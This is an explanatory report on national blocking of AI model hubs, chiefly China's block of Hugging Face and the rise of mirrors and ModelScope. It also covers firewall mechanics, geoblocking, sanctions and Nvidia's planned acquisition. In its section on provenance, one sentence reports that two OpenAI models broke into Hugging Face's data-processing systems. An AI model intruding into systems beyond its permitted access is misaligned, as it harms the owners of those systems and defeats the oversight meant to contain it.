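# National blocking of AI model hubs and its effects on open-weight distribution and safety practice

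## What is a model hub, and what does it do besides storing files?

A model hub is a website that hosts AI models for download, along with their documentation and version history, and moderates what people upload. Most of what it hosts is weights, the numbers a model learned in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of arithmetic, and produces a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. Anyone who has the weights and a computer large enough to hold them can run or alter the model without asking its developer. A model is open-weight if anyone may download its weights, even if its developer doesn't disclose the training data or code. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, and customers send their requests there.

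The largest hub is Hugging Face, a company that three French entrepreneurs founded in New York in 2016. China blocks it and has its own hubs, and both the United States and China are writing rules on which models people may use, host or send abroad. How far have these barriers split the distribution of open-weight models into separate national systems? How does a split affect efforts to trace a model's origin, remove a dangerous model, spread safety documentation and agree on rules for release? The answers depend on what passes through a hub besides the weights.

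### One model from upload to use

Suppose a laboratory has trained a language model with 8 billion weights and wants to release it. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, the model takes up about 16 gigabytes. On the hub, the laboratory opens a repository, which is a folder with a fixed name and a recorded history. It uploads the weights there, together with some much smaller files. One gives the number and width of the layers, and another maps pieces of text to numbers. The laboratory usually includes a licence, and it also uploads a model card, which describes the model's uses, limits, training and evaluations.

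Hugging Face built its repositories on Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Git copes badly with very large files, so the company uses an add-on named LFS that lets it handle files of several gigabytes (SiliconANGLE, 2024). LFS keeps the weights in separate storage and leaves a short text file, called a pointer, in the repository. The pointer contains the weight file's size and its content hash, a short code computed from the file that changes whenever the file does. When a laboratory saves a new version, Git computes an identifier from everything in the repository, including the pointers, and from the previous version's identifier. Changing a single weight therefore changes the hash, the pointer and the version identifier. Anyone who recorded the old identifier can use it to retrieve exactly the old model, as long as the hub still has it.

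Most users write the name of a model's repository into a program instead of clicking a download link. A software library then fetches the files, keeps a local copy and assembles the model. It normally fetches the newest version unless the program specifies a version identifier. One common library is Transformers, which Hugging Face maintains. It looks up the model's design in the configuration file, picks the matching code and fills in the weights. If it has no code for a new design, the model will not load in the ordinary way until somebody supplies that code. For this reason Eric Hartford, who made the open-weight model Dolphin, told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face goes from a 'scrappy' startup named after an emoji*, that Transformers is "the gatekeeper for model releases". Once the files have arrived, the model can run on the user's own hardware without connecting to the hub.

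Other people then upload their own versions. One person quantises the model, storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which shrinks the file to about 4 gigabytes, small enough for a good laptop. Another fine-tunes it, training it a little further on medical text. A third trains away its refusals of harmful requests and publishes the result as an uncensored model. These versions are all derivative models. Their weight files differ from the original, so their content hashes differ too, and comparing hashes will not show that the models are related. Instead, the uploader names the base model in the derivative's model card. Hugging Face uses these entries to build a family tree, which visitors can follow up to the original or down to its descendants, but an uploader can leave the entry out or get it wrong.

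### Four jobs at one address

Distribution is a hub's most visible job, and it is expensive. Sending the 16-gigabyte model to 100,000 people means transferring 1.6 petabytes, which few university groups could do from their own servers. Distribution also includes helping people find models, and a hub's search, rankings and download counts steer them towards some models and away from others.

A model hub also records the origin of each file, including the account that uploaded it, the date, the version history, the hashes and the declared base model. A matching hash proves that a file is the one the hub recorded, but not who trained the model. To know that, a downloader has to trust that the account belongs to the laboratory it names, which depends on the hub's checks and security. That security has failed at least once. According to DW, OpenAI said in July 2026 that two of its models had broken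 into Hugging Face's data-processing systems. An intruder able to replace both a weight file and its pointer could deceive every user who had not noted the earlier identifier.

Unlike the weights, a model's documentation keeps changing after release. If a laboratory discovers six weeks after release that its model gives dangerous answers about drug doses, it can add a warning to the model card, and every later visitor will see it. Someone who downloaded the model in the first week has a copy of the card without that warning. People also use the discussion pages attached to the repository to report faults.

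Moderation is how a hub handles models that are illegal, malicious or against its rules. The hub can scan files for hidden code, label a model, or require users to accept terms before they download it. The strongest measure is a takedown, which removes a hosted model. This ends downloads from that repository but doesn't affect copies people already have.

A network block is meant to stop distribution, but it also blocks the hub's other three functions because they share the same address. The filter acts on traffic to the whole site, so it has no practical way to block the weights while letting through the model card, the version history and the form for reporting abuse. People behind the block then look for the weights elsewhere, on a mirror (a site that copies the hub's files) or on a domestic hub where somebody has re-uploaded them.

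When someone copies a model to another hub, some of what the original hub offered survives. An unaltered weights file has the same content hash on both hubs, and the licence and model card can be copied with it. But a copy made in March lacks a warning added in April unless someone synchronises the two, and a takedown on one hub leaves the file on the other. The version identifiers will usually differ too if the copier started a fresh repository instead of reproducing the old history. Links to derivatives may point to pages that the reader cannot open. A user behind the block who finds something alarming in a model cannot report it directly on the page where the developer would look.

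The loss from a block is easy to exaggerate. Even without one, takedowns never reached copies that had already been downloaded, and uploaders could always leave the base model unnamed. A domestic hub can also do all four jobs for its own users, perhaps well. Any damage would be to the connections between hubs, because a record, warning or removal on one may have no counterpart on another. That has to be measured case by case, since the existence of a block doesn't show whether it has happened.

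### The size of Hugging Face and its sale to Nvidia

Nvidia, the dominant AI chip company, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face. In the announcement, *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face*, Nvidia's chief executive, Huang (2026), gave the most recent official count of the hub's contents, with more than 3 million models, 500,000 datasets and 1 million applications. He also reported that more than 18 million developers, researchers and creators and more than 200,000 companies use the site.

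Other published counts are lower. iHeart's *Nvidia Agrees To Buy Hugging Face For $12.9 Billion* (2026) gave over 13 million registered users as of early 2026, and growth during the year could explain the gap. SiliconANGLE cited Huang's post for 500,000 datasets and "four times as many models", or 2 million, but Huang's post gives 3 million, so the lower figure is probably a mistake. "Models" here means repositories. The laboratory's original, the 4-bit version and the medical version count as three, so far fewer models were trained from scratch.

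Nvidia's price for Hugging Face is $12.93 billion. According to EconoTimes' *Reuters Says DOJ Asks How Nvidia-Hugging Face Deal Could Affect AI Rivals* (2026), Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator allots about $11.9 billion to Hugging Face's stockholders and up to about $1 billion in equity to employees who join Nvidia. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, subject to regulatory approval and other conditions. In *英伟达抛千亿收购，中国会出手吗？*, an analysis for the Shanghai news site Guancha, 赖 (2026) estimates Hugging Face's annual revenue at about $150 million, which would make the price about 86 times revenue.

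So Nvidia is paying for something other than current income. Jed Ellerbroek, a portfolio manager quoted in Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal*, estimates that seven companies supply about 70 percent of Nvidia's revenue, and some of them are developing their own chips. Cheap, plentiful open-weight models would give Nvidia more customers and make it less dependent on those seven.

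Huang promised that Hugging Face would remain open to the entire AI ecosystem, support open models "from every model builder", and keep working with other companies' clouds and chips. He also promised that developers would not have to use Nvidia hardware. Inside the Suits' *NVIDIA buys Hugging Face* (2026), a web page that tracks these promises, lists three commitments from the securities filing: an open platform, freedom for users to upload and download the models and datasets they choose, and support for other chip makers. It attributes the promise about Nvidia hardware only to Huang's personal account, but that promise also appears in his post on the company's blog.

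Few of the critics expect Nvidia to shut competitors out. Jon Peddie Research, a firm that follows the graphics-chip industry, argues that doing so would destroy what Nvidia is paying for, and that Nvidia only needs its own route through the platform to work exceptionally well. Hartford told Forlini that Transformers already leans towards Nvidia because most users have Nvidia chips, and that ownership will add a motive to disfavour other chips. Naveen Chhabra, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Axios that Nvidia will see which models and datasets are becoming popular weeks before the trade press does. The British technology site The Register is harsher and wants regulators to stop the sale. It compared the deal to a car maker buying the main channel for distributing fuel, according to 虎嗅网's *英伟达129亿美元收购Hugging Face，交易预计2027年完成* (2026).

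Forlini cites a Financial Times report that Hugging Face's founders turned down $500 million from Nvidia in 2025 because the investment would have made Nvidia the largest minority shareholder. Clément Delangue, the hub's chief executive, did not confirm the offer. In an interview quoted by DW, he now describes the plan as running an "independently neutral platform within the Nvidia team".

Most of this argument is about chips. The pledge on uploading and downloading matters more for distributing models across borders, but it has a limit. Hugging Face is already subject to American law, so if the US government forbade it to host a Chinese model, no promise by its owner would keep the model up. The sale does change the owner's exposure to governments. For example, Huang stepped down from Nvidia in November and returned eleven days later. Xinhua's *NVIDIA board reinstates Jensen Huang as president,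 CEO and board director* (2026) reported that the board said it had received input from senior levels of the US government and was confident that his return posed no national security risk.

The US Justice Department is examining the purchase. *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) relayed an account from two unnamed people that the department is asking whether Nvidia would "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and could use it to hurt rivals. CNBC separately confirmed the inquiry, but not those questions. About half of Hugging Face's staff work in Paris, and Euronews (2026) expected European competition regulators to take an interest. In the latest report on the deal, EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (4 December 2026), Delangue said that the upheaval at Nvidia had not derailed the plan, and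 the companies were still waiting for clearance.

China has a stake in who owns Hugging Face, even though it blocks the site, because Chinese laboratories publish there to reach users abroad. 赖 argues that an American chip maker in control of the platform could affect how people find, download and run Chinese models. Chinese rules let the antitrust authority demand a filing when there is evidence that a merger restricts or may restrict competition. In 2020 the authority attached conditions to Nvidia's purchase of the Israeli network-equipment maker Mellanox, including a ban on forcing Chinese customers to buy products in bundles, and in 2024 it opened an investigation of Nvidia in connection with that deal. Regulators in China and other jurisdictions also put pressure on Nvidia's $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm, which Nvidia abandoned. As of 4 December 2026, there was no public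 sign that China had opened a review of the Hugging Face purchase.

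## Who blocks model hubs, and by what means?

Either a state or the hub itself can block access to a model hub. A state can impose a network block, using internet filters to stop people in its territory from reaching the site, as China first did to Hugging Face in 2023. A hub can geoblock a country by rejecting connections from there, usually because a law or sanctions make it risky to serve those users. Civitai, a hub for image-generating models, geoblocked the United Kingdom in 2025.

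### China and Hugging Face in 2023

Hugging Face was trying to attract Chinese users when its access problems in China began. It opened an account on the Chinese messaging service WeChat in November 2022, and volunteers started a Chinese-language blog for it in April 2023, according to *Hugging Face Blocked! “Self-Castrating” China’s ML Development + Jordan at APEC*, an article by the pseudonymous L-Squared in the newsletter ChinaTalk. On 11 April, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, released draft rules for generative AI. On 8 May, a user of the question-and-answer site Zhihu wrote that Hugging Face would not load and asked what others made of it.

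Service resumed soon afterwards, and in July the company's China lead spoke at a government-sponsored AI conference in Shanghai. The final rules took effect on 15 August. By 12 September the site was unreachable again. The blogger Kevin Xu posted about the block that day, as he later recalled in *China may stay permanently behind the US in generative AI*.

Hugging Face acknowledged the problem on 20 October. *Open-source AI firm Hugging Face confirms ‘regrettable accessibility issues’ in China* (Matsakis, 2023) quotes a spokesperson who said there was "not much we can do against government regulations for now", without naming a regulation. Neither Matsakis nor L-Squared reports any announcement or explanation from the Chinese government.

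One Beijing engineer, who posted on Zhihu as Johnson7788, sought an explanation by contacting the company and running network tests. On 19 September he concluded that the Cyberspace Administration had imposed the block, which he called "self-castration". He then telephoned a series of government bodies, each of which referred him to another. On 30 September he emailed the national centre for cybersecurity emergencies to say that training models had become almost impossible. He also asked the chatbot on the government's services site which department was responsible, and it replied that the question was too profound. His posts had about 1,000 upvotes when they disappeared in mid-October, and Matsakis found that the whole thread had gone.

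Most of the comments that L-Squared translated are gloomy. One writer predicted that China would "inevitably be behind" in AI, and another complained that the domestic alternatives were full of traps and awkward to adapt to. But a doctoral student at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences got more than 200 upvotes for arguing that Hugging Face plainly broke the generative AI rules and that the authorities should have acted sooner. These comments come from one thread, probably from people who used the hub, so they don't reliably show what Chinese developers in general thought.

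The block affected some users more than others. Researchers at companies and universities often have a legal way to use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere that fetches pages for the user, but hobbyists and beginners often don't. The authorities had recently confiscated three years' salary from a programmer who used a VPN. Draft security requirements from that autumn would have barred companies that offered chatbots to the Chinese public from training on information that the firewall blocks, which would include datasets on Hugging Face. The draft also ruled out foundation models that were not registered with the regulator, which meant nearly every model on the site.

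More recently, users in China have reported losing access to hf.space as well. This domain hosts Hugging Face's Spaces, small web applications that let visitors try a model in the browser without downloading it. Because the domain is separate, a filter rule written for huggingface.co would not block it. The evidence for the hf.space block is thin. In a thread on the company's forum, *Hf.space has been blocked in China*, one commenter cites complaints from many Chinese networks but adds that nobody has published a formal measurement.

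### How the filter works

China can block a site nationally because its government controls the country's gateways to the global internet. According to Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political freedom, every internet provider has to connect through operators overseen by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. The filtering equipment at these gateways is informally known as the Great Firewall. *GFWeb* (Hoang, Dalek and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of its web filters. *Measuring the Great Firewall's Multi-layered Web Filtering Apparatus* (Hoang and Feamster, 2024) is a plainer version by two of the same researchers.

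When someone in Shanghai types in the address of a site on the firewall's blocklists, the browser first sends a query to a name server to get the site's numerical address. These queries are ordinarily unencrypted, so the firewall can detect the listed name. It then sends back a forged answer containing a false address. The firewall is usually closer to the user than the name server is, so the forgery tends to arrive before the real answer, and the browser goes to the wrong place.

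A user who obtains the true address some other way then meets a second layer of filtering. The browser and the site's server open a connection by exchanging three short packets, and the firewall starts tracking the connection at the first one. On an unencrypted (HTTP) connection, the browser then sends the names of the site and the requested page as readable text. On an encrypted (HTTPS) connection, the two computers first agree on how to encrypt their traffic, in an exchange called the TLS handshake. The browser's first message in that handshake normally includes the site's name, unencrypted, so that a server hosting several sites can identify which one the visitor wants.

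If the firewall finds a listed name in either place, it sends three reset packets to each end. A reset is the normal signal to end a connection, so both computers close it. Retrying immediately often fails too, because earlier studies found that the firewall keeps disrupting connections between the same user and the same server port for 90 seconds. For some domains, Hoang and colleagues found that the firewall silently discards the traffic for up to 350 seconds.

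China's firewall has separate blocklists for name lookups, HTTP and HTTPS, which overlap only in part. About 7,100 domains were on all three lists for at least three months, while another 21,800 were on the lookup and HTTP lists but not the HTTPS one. Hoang and Feamster give the example of geti2p.net, which a user in China could reach by storing the correct IP address on the computer and connecting over HTTPS. This method fails for sites on the HTTPS list. The firewall can also discard all traffic to an IP address, whatever the domain name, but many large sites share addresses with others, so this risks cutting off unrelated services.

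Encryption also makes a single model harder to block than a whole hub. On Hugging Face, the model's name comes after "huggingface.co/" in the web address, and the browser sends that part only once encryption has begun. The firewall can therefore detect a connection to Hugging Face, but not which model the user wants. Hoang and colleagues point out that on unencrypted connections, it can block individual pages by looking for keywords in their addresses. A government that objects to one model on an encrypted hub has to block the entire site, tolerate the model or persuade the hub to act.

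GitHub, the site where most programmers share code, has benefited from this all-or-nothing choice. China blocked it in 2013, and the technology executive Kai-Fu Lee publicly criticised the decision. It became unreachable again in October 2023 but was back by the 18th. L-Squared thinks Chinese programmers' dependence on the site has prevented a permanent ban. Hugging Face, which is much newer and has fewer users, evidently did not have that protection.

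A hub can also remove individual models itself. A few weeks after Hugging Face confirmed the Chinese block, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* reported that the company had taken down models imitating Xi's singing but still hosted similar ones of Joe Biden. The report gives no evidence that the company removed the models to get the site unblocked.

### How strong the evidence is

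OONI, the usual source of evidence for network blocks, relies on volunteers who run an app that tests whether they can reach particular sites. Around 7 July 2023, between Hugging Face's two outages, China began blocking OONI itself, using forged DNS responses and interfering with connection handshakes. OONI recorded a large and lasting drop in measurements from the country, so it is a weak source for what happened that September.

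The best evidence comes from GFWeb, a system that Hoang and colleagues built. It works because China's firewall reacts to traffic in both directions and doesn't wait for a connection to be complete. A machine outside China sends the first packet of a connection and then, without waiting for a reply, a second packet naming the site under test. The researchers' own machine in China receives both packets but is set not to reply, so any reset that comes back must come from equipment in between. The researchers also ran the test from inside China outwards, and they tested each domain at three different times of day so that a lost packet would not mislead them. From February 2022 to September 2023, they tested 1.02 billion domains.

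The GFWeb study lists huggingface.co among the prominent AI sites that China's Great Firewall began to censor around the time of the April draft rules. Chiu (2024), writing for the news site Rest of World, used GFWeb's data to date the start of the block to 7 May 2023, the day before the complaint on Zhihu. In comparisons with other measurement projects, GFWeb detected every domain that Censored Planet had found on the HTTPS blocklist and more than 70 percent of those that OONI had found.

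A network measurement, user complaints and the company's own statement all point to a block, and there is little reason to doubt it. What happened between May and September is less clear. L-Squared reports that service came back after the start date given by GFWeb, although that date is sometimes taken to mean that the site was unavailable from then on. The two accounts are compatible if the authorities lifted the block and later restored it, or if the filter worked only some of the time. Short blocks are common on the HTTPS list, where domains tend to stay for less time than on the other two lists.

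### When the hub turns visitors away

Geoblocking needs no control over the network. When a visitor connects, the hub's servers look up the country of the visitor's IP address and send back a refusal or an explanatory page. Since the hub can read the request, it can refuse access to the whole site, one paid feature or one model. For example, the user HarrytheOrange complained on one Hugging Face model's page, in *Model application form aren't available in certain region*, that the form for requesting access did not work in some places, but did not say why.

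A VPN can get around both network blocks and geoblocks. It hides the site's name from the network's filter and shows the hub an IP address in another country.

Users can find it hard to tell whether a filter or the hub itself is blocking them. A reset connection suggests a filter, and an error message from the site suggests the hub, but neither sign is conclusive. Opinio Juris' *The Right to Science Under Siege* (2026) reports that Iranian users of Autodesk, a design software maker that excludes Iran because of US sanctions, get either a "403 Forbidden" error or a dropped connection. A 403 error may also have nothing to do with the user's country. In the forum thread *Cannot access huggingface.co using specific IP Address*, a user reported getting one from a single address while other addresses worked normally.

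#### Civitai leaves the United Kingdom

Civitai stopped serving the United Kingdom at 11:59 pm UTC on 24 July 2025. It blamed the Online Safety Act, which covers services with user-generated content that people in Britain can reach, wherever the company is based. Shakes Fist copied Civitai's announcement in full to the technology site Slashdot, in *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*. According to the announcement, the company chose to geoblock the country as its "last possible option", although Shakes Fist introduced the text by writing that the UK was blocking the site.

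Civitai objected mainly to the cost of compliance and the personal risk to managers. It said the Act requires two legal risk assessments, continuing audits, age checks and more moderation, and that the regulator's guidance runs to over 3,000 pages. It estimated that compliance would take hundreds of hours and tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, plus legal and moderation staff it could not afford. It also cited fines of up to £18 million or 10 percent of global revenue, whichever is greater, and possible criminal liability for managers. Civitai wrote that it could not expect to go unnoticed because it had met the Home Office several times.

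This is the company's justification for its own decision, and some people didn't accept it. The forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* reproduces the notice that British visitors saw. One commenter there thought the outcome unsurprising for a site used to make sexual images of people without their consent. The two explanations are compatible, because the Act would require more moderation from a hub that attracts more of this material.

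Ofcom, the regulator that enforces the Act, accepts that some services may geoblock the country instead of protecting their British users, saying "That is their choice." It also closed investigations into four file-sharing services over child sexual abuse material because they had blocked British visitors, though it reserved the right to reopen the cases.

#### Sanctions

American sanctions restrict hubs because the largest ones are American companies. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) state that its services may be subject to US and other sanctions and export-control laws, and that users must comply with these laws when using the site. The clause names no countries and leaves users to work out whether they qualify. It also does not specify whether Hugging Face would block a visitor in Tehran or Sevastopol. A separate clause lets the company suspend or cancel services if a change in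 the law materially restricts its ability to provide them.

GitHub is far more specific. In 2019 it was restricting private repositories in sanctioned places, and in GitHub's *Global software collaboration in the face of sanctions* (2019) it promised to press regulators for as much access as possible. The position now varies a good deal from place to place, according to GitHub's page on trade controls:

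- In Iran, developers can use all public and private services, free or paid, under a licence from the US Treasury.
- In Cuba, its cloud services are generally available.
- In Crimea and the separatist areas of Donetsk and Luhansk, individuals can use free public repositories for personal communication but not for business. Private repositories and paid services are unavailable.
- In North Korea, GitHub provides no service.

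GitHub determines users' locations from their IP addresses and payment history, not their nationality. Some government officials and people on US sanctions lists lose access wherever they live. GitHub believes the law bars it from letting users download or delete the contents of a restricted private repository. An individual with a free account can get access to the files by making the repository public, but cannot make it private again.

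These limits can disappear quickly when policy changes. After the US relaxed its sanctions and export controls on Syria, GitHub announced that it was restoring private and paid features there and expected the change to reach accounts within a week. Public repositories had been available in Syria all along. Because sanctions mostly left the public part of GitHub open, they have restricted the sharing of open code there much less than China's firewall restricted sharing on Hugging Face.

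### Reports from other countries, and bans on chatbots

Reports of trouble reaching Hugging Face from other countries are difficult to interpret. In *Hugging Face Website Access Issue in Pakistan*, a student describes getting error 429 unless they use a VPN. Sites return this error when they receive too many requests from one address, so the student's connection was reaching the hub, and the error is not evidence of a Pakistani state block. For Iran, the tracker Voidly's *Is Hugging Face blocked in Iran?* had suspended its live checks in late November 2026 and gave no verdict. Even a failed connection from Iran could result from either the country's own filtering or American sanctions.

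Banning a chatbot is different from blocking a model hub, although both may use the same filters. China blocked ChatGPT's domain on 2 March 2023, two months before it first blocked Hugging Face, according to Chiu. OpenAI was already geoblocking users in China. Because ChatGPT's weights were not public, people who lost the service could reach the model only through unofficial sites that relayed requests. If a government bans the chatbot app of a laboratory that also publishes its weights, residents can still download the weights from a hub and run the model on their own computers, or use it through another company's service. If the government blocks the hub instead, the app keeps working, but developers lose access to the files they would need to study or change the model.

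### Stated and inferred reasons

British and US laws cut off access to model hubs as a side effect of pursuing other aims, which both governments have stated publicly. The Online Safety Act is meant to protect people, especially children, from illegal and harmful material. US sanctions are meant to pressure governments and named people, and GitHub argues that keeping developers connected also serves American foreign policy.

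China's reasons for its block can only be inferred, and the most common explanation is control of content. L-Squared notes that Hugging Face offered code and demonstrations of models that did not comply with China's generative AI rules, which require the output of public services to obey existing controls on online speech. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, told Chiu that the Communist Party is sensitive about content-generation platforms it does not control. He thinks a block may not stop developers who have VPNs, but it makes it harder for an ordinary person to produce, say, a video mocking the leadership. Apart from sites that used ChatGPT's technology, most of the blocked AI sites in GFWeb's data were image and video editing tools.

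The timing fits this explanation only loosely. The first block came in May, when the rules Matsakis suggested as a possible cause were still a draft. They took effect in August. The reports about hf.space also fit it poorly. If the worry was ordinary people generating forbidden images, the Spaces applications were the obvious target, yet they seem to have stayed reachable long after the main site was blocked. However, people usually find those applications through the main site.

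Hoang and colleagues also see economic protectionism in the blocking of foreign AI sites, because many Chinese companies launched their own services soon after the rules appeared. L-Squared treats this as a secondary aim. In 2020 the government had hired Gitee, a Chinese code-sharing site, to build a national open-source repository, and the AI rules encourage home-grown technology. Self-reliance also had a security rationale, since the Biden administration was reportedly considering export controls on future language models. But if the block was meant to promote domestic hubs, it came early. In July 2023, ModelScope, the leading Chinese hub, had just over 1,000 models, while Hugging Face had more than 200,000.

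Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, told Chiu he thinks the authorities simply applied their existing censorship procedures to a new kind of site. They block the sites with the most traffic first, then block others in batches as they discover them. If he is right, China may never have made a separate decision about open-weight models, and may have blocked Hugging Face only because it was a large foreign AI site.

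## What replaces a blocked hub, and how far has distribution split?

The two main substitutes for Hugging Face in China are mirrors of the site and domestic hubs with their own accounts, pages and rules. Developers can use either without having chosen it, because common software tools select the source automatically.

### Mirrors of Hugging Face

The best-known mirror is hf-mirror.com. Its operator describes it as a public-benefit project that helps developers in China download models and datasets quickly and reliably, and asks visitors for donations. The home page does not name the operator, but it links the site's own download program to a GitHub account called padeoe, whose owner gives Nanjing as their location. The owner of that account may therefore also run the mirror.

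Visitors can search the mirror and download files in a browser, or point Hugging Face's own tools at it. They cannot log in, which is a problem for gated models such as Llama 2. Hugging Face releases these only to users who have accepted the developer's terms. According to the mirror's instructions, the user must log in to the official site, apply there, get an access token (a code that proves permission) and give it to the download tool. Someone in China therefore still needs a VPN or some other way around the block to get these models the first time. Gated models made up about 3.6 percent of Hugging Face downloads in 2025, according to Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, the largest study of the site's download records.

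HF-Mirror's home page does not explain whether the site stores its own copies or fetches each file on request. Olah, a free program for running a private mirror, fetches files from Hugging Face on request and keeps them in a cache. It checks the size of the cache every hour and deletes some files when the total passes a limit. A mirror of this kind can supply whatever Hugging Face has at that moment, plus whatever remains in the cache, but it needs a server that can still reach Hugging Face.

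There is at least one other public mirror, Sufy's *Huggingface 镜像站*, which a content-delivery company runs and also presents as a public-benefit project. These sites openly advertise that they relay a site China blocks. If the authorities had mainly wanted to keep foreign weights out, they could easily have targeted the mirrors. The mirrors' survival fits better with the explanations based on online content or routine censorship of large foreign sites.

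### Chinese hubs

Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, launched ModelScope in November 2022, six months before China first blocked Hugging Face, so it did not begin as a response to the block. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), ModelScope's own report, describes the platform as open, neutral and non-profit, while 赖 calls it Alibaba's. The report lists Alibaba's rivals Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI among more than 1,000 companies and institutions that publish there.

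By its own count, ModelScope has more than 170,000 models, nearly 30,000 datasets and over 25 million users, compared with the 18 million users Huang gave for Hugging Face. But each company counts its own users, perhaps by different rules, and ModelScope also attracts people with free computing, having given away more than 100 million hours on AI chips. It also has a developer centre in Hangzhou, where over 60 developers moved in within weeks of its opening in November 2025, according to China Services Info's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026).

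OpenCSG is less well known than ModelScope but has more repositories in the one independent count that covers both. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution*, collected the repository listings of five hubs to study the security of models that come with custom code. They counted 2,107,935 repositories on Hugging Face, 192,556 on OpenCSG and 68,736 on ModelScope. OpenCSG owes much of its size to copying. In 2024 it added a feature for importing repositories from other hubs in bulk. Users and importers created 3,863 custom-code repositories there in August 2024, nearly two thirds of all those the study found on the site, and three in September.

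Siddiq and colleagues' count for ModelScope, 68,736, is less than half the hub's own figure, which passed 140,000 in January 2026. They may have collected their data months before publishing, since ModelScope reported a similar number in mid-2025. Their method could also have missed repositories that the site doesn't list publicly.

Other Chinese hubs appear mostly as alternative download sources in software manuals. *Use mirror to download models and datasets*, the manual for the language-model library MindNLP, lists ModelScope, WiseModel (from the company 始智AI), a collection of Hugging Face repositories on Gitee AI (an offshoot of the code-sharing site Gitee), and a download service called AI快站. According to the manual, no single source has every model. Hubs that companies operate in China are subject to Chinese law, including its controls on online content, regardless of where a model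 was first published.

A country can also have a domestic hub without blocking the global one. India's government runs AIKosh, a platform for datasets and models that supplements Hugging Face. In Longpre and colleagues' data, Indian developers' models accounted for 3.4 percent of Hugging Face's downloads of recent models, about the same share as British developers' models.

### How software hides the switch

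Hugging Face's download tools look up the hub's address in a setting called HF_ENDPOINT. If a user sets it to the address of HF-Mirror, every later request goes there. Model names and file formats stay the same, so a program that requests the model "gpt2" needs no other change. However, some datasets come with their own download script, and the user has to edit the address in that script by hand.

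MindNLP goes further and uses HF-Mirror by default, so users have to change a setting to use the official hub. A student who installs the library and copies the first example from the manual gets the weights from a donation-funded site whose operator they may never have heard of.

Xinference's *Download Sources* describes a different rule. The program, which runs models, normally downloads them from Hugging Face but switches to ModelScope when it detects that the computer's language is Simplified Chinese. Language is a rough guide to location, so a developer in Vancouver whose computer is set to Simplified Chinese would get files from ModelScope even though Hugging Face isn't blocked there, and one in Shanghai who works in English would be sent to the blocked site. Users can override the choice, and Xinference's page for each model lists the hubs that carry it.

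Tools for large data centres also treat the hubs as near-equivalents. Dragonfly, a system first built for Alibaba, distributes files across many machines. If 200 machines each download a 130-gigabyte model, the hub has to send 26 terabytes; with Dragonfly, one machine fetches the model and the others pass pieces among themselves. Madduri, in *P2P-Accelerated AI Model Downloads*, explains that Dragonfly now accepts addresses from both Hugging Face and ModelScope in the same format, so an engineer can switch hubs by changing the prefix. The hubs still issue separate access tokens, and the main version of a repository is normally called "main" on Hugging Face and "master" on ModelScope. Dragonfly also treats copies of the same model on the two hubs as unrelated files, though Madduri lists the ability to match them as a possible future feature.

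With these tools, the split creates little extra work for people downloading weights. The tools also make the split hard to see, because users don't need to name the hub that supplied the weights, either in their programs or in papers describing the work.

### Comparing the catalogues

No published study appears to match the contents of Hugging Face and ModelScope model by model, but their total counts limit how much the two can overlap. The first row below repeats the figures from the time of the block. The later rows come from *Models Are Codes* (2024), Longpre and colleagues, 赖, China Services Info, and Shanghai Jiao Tong University's *Open-Source AI* (2025).

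| Date | Hugging Face models | ModelScope models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | over 200,000 | just over 1,000 | about 200 to 1 |
| July 2024 | 752,269 | 5,749 | 131 to 1 |
| Mid-2025 | about 1.88 million | over 70,000 | about 27 to 1 |
| Start of 2026 | about 2.43 million | over 140,000 | about 17 to 1 |

ModelScope, China's main domestic hub, has grown much faster than Hugging Face since the block. But at the start of 2026 it had only about 6 percent as many models, so at least roughly 94 percent of Hugging Face's repositories had no counterpart there. By August, Hugging Face had added more than 500,000 repositories, about three times ModelScope's entire catalogue.

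This is the best evidence for fragmentation, but it counts a one-person experiment the same as a model that millions use. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about half of the models on the site have fewer than 200 downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that the 2,875 models that ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one of 265 weeks accounted for 49.6 percent of all downloads. (Hugging Face's report attributes that 49.6 percent to just 200 models, which looks like a misreading of the study.) If the few thousand most popular models are on both hubs, most users will find what they want on either.

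Prominent models usually seem to be published on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. The table below lists eight examples, with the date of the evidence that each is on ModelScope.

| Model | Developer | Date | Evidence for ModelScope |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | July 2025 | ModelScope |
| Phi-4-mini-flash-reasoning | Microsoft | July 2025 | ModelScope |
| Devstral-Small-2507 | Mistral | July 2025 | ModelScope |
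| Gemma 3n | Google | July 2025 | ModelScope |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | ModelScope |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | March 2026 | Madduri |
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu AI | 2026 | 赖 |
| Fenghe | China Meteorological Administration | 2026 | 赖 |

Hugging Face's own model is on the list, so it is available from the main domestic hub of a country that blocks Hugging Face. Fenghe is more surprising because a Chinese government agency published it on a site that the government blocks. The list is not a random sample, since it covers well-known releases that somebody thought worth announcing, and ModelScope lacks most of the models on Hugging Face. ModelScope's updates also don't specify whether Google or Microsoft uploaded the models or somebody else copied them, which affects whether anyone will keep the copies up to date.

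Older models fit the same pattern. *Supported models and datasets*, the manual for the Swift training toolkit, lists both the ModelScope and Hugging Face addresses of each model the toolkit supports, and Alibaba's early Qwen models have identical names on both hubs.

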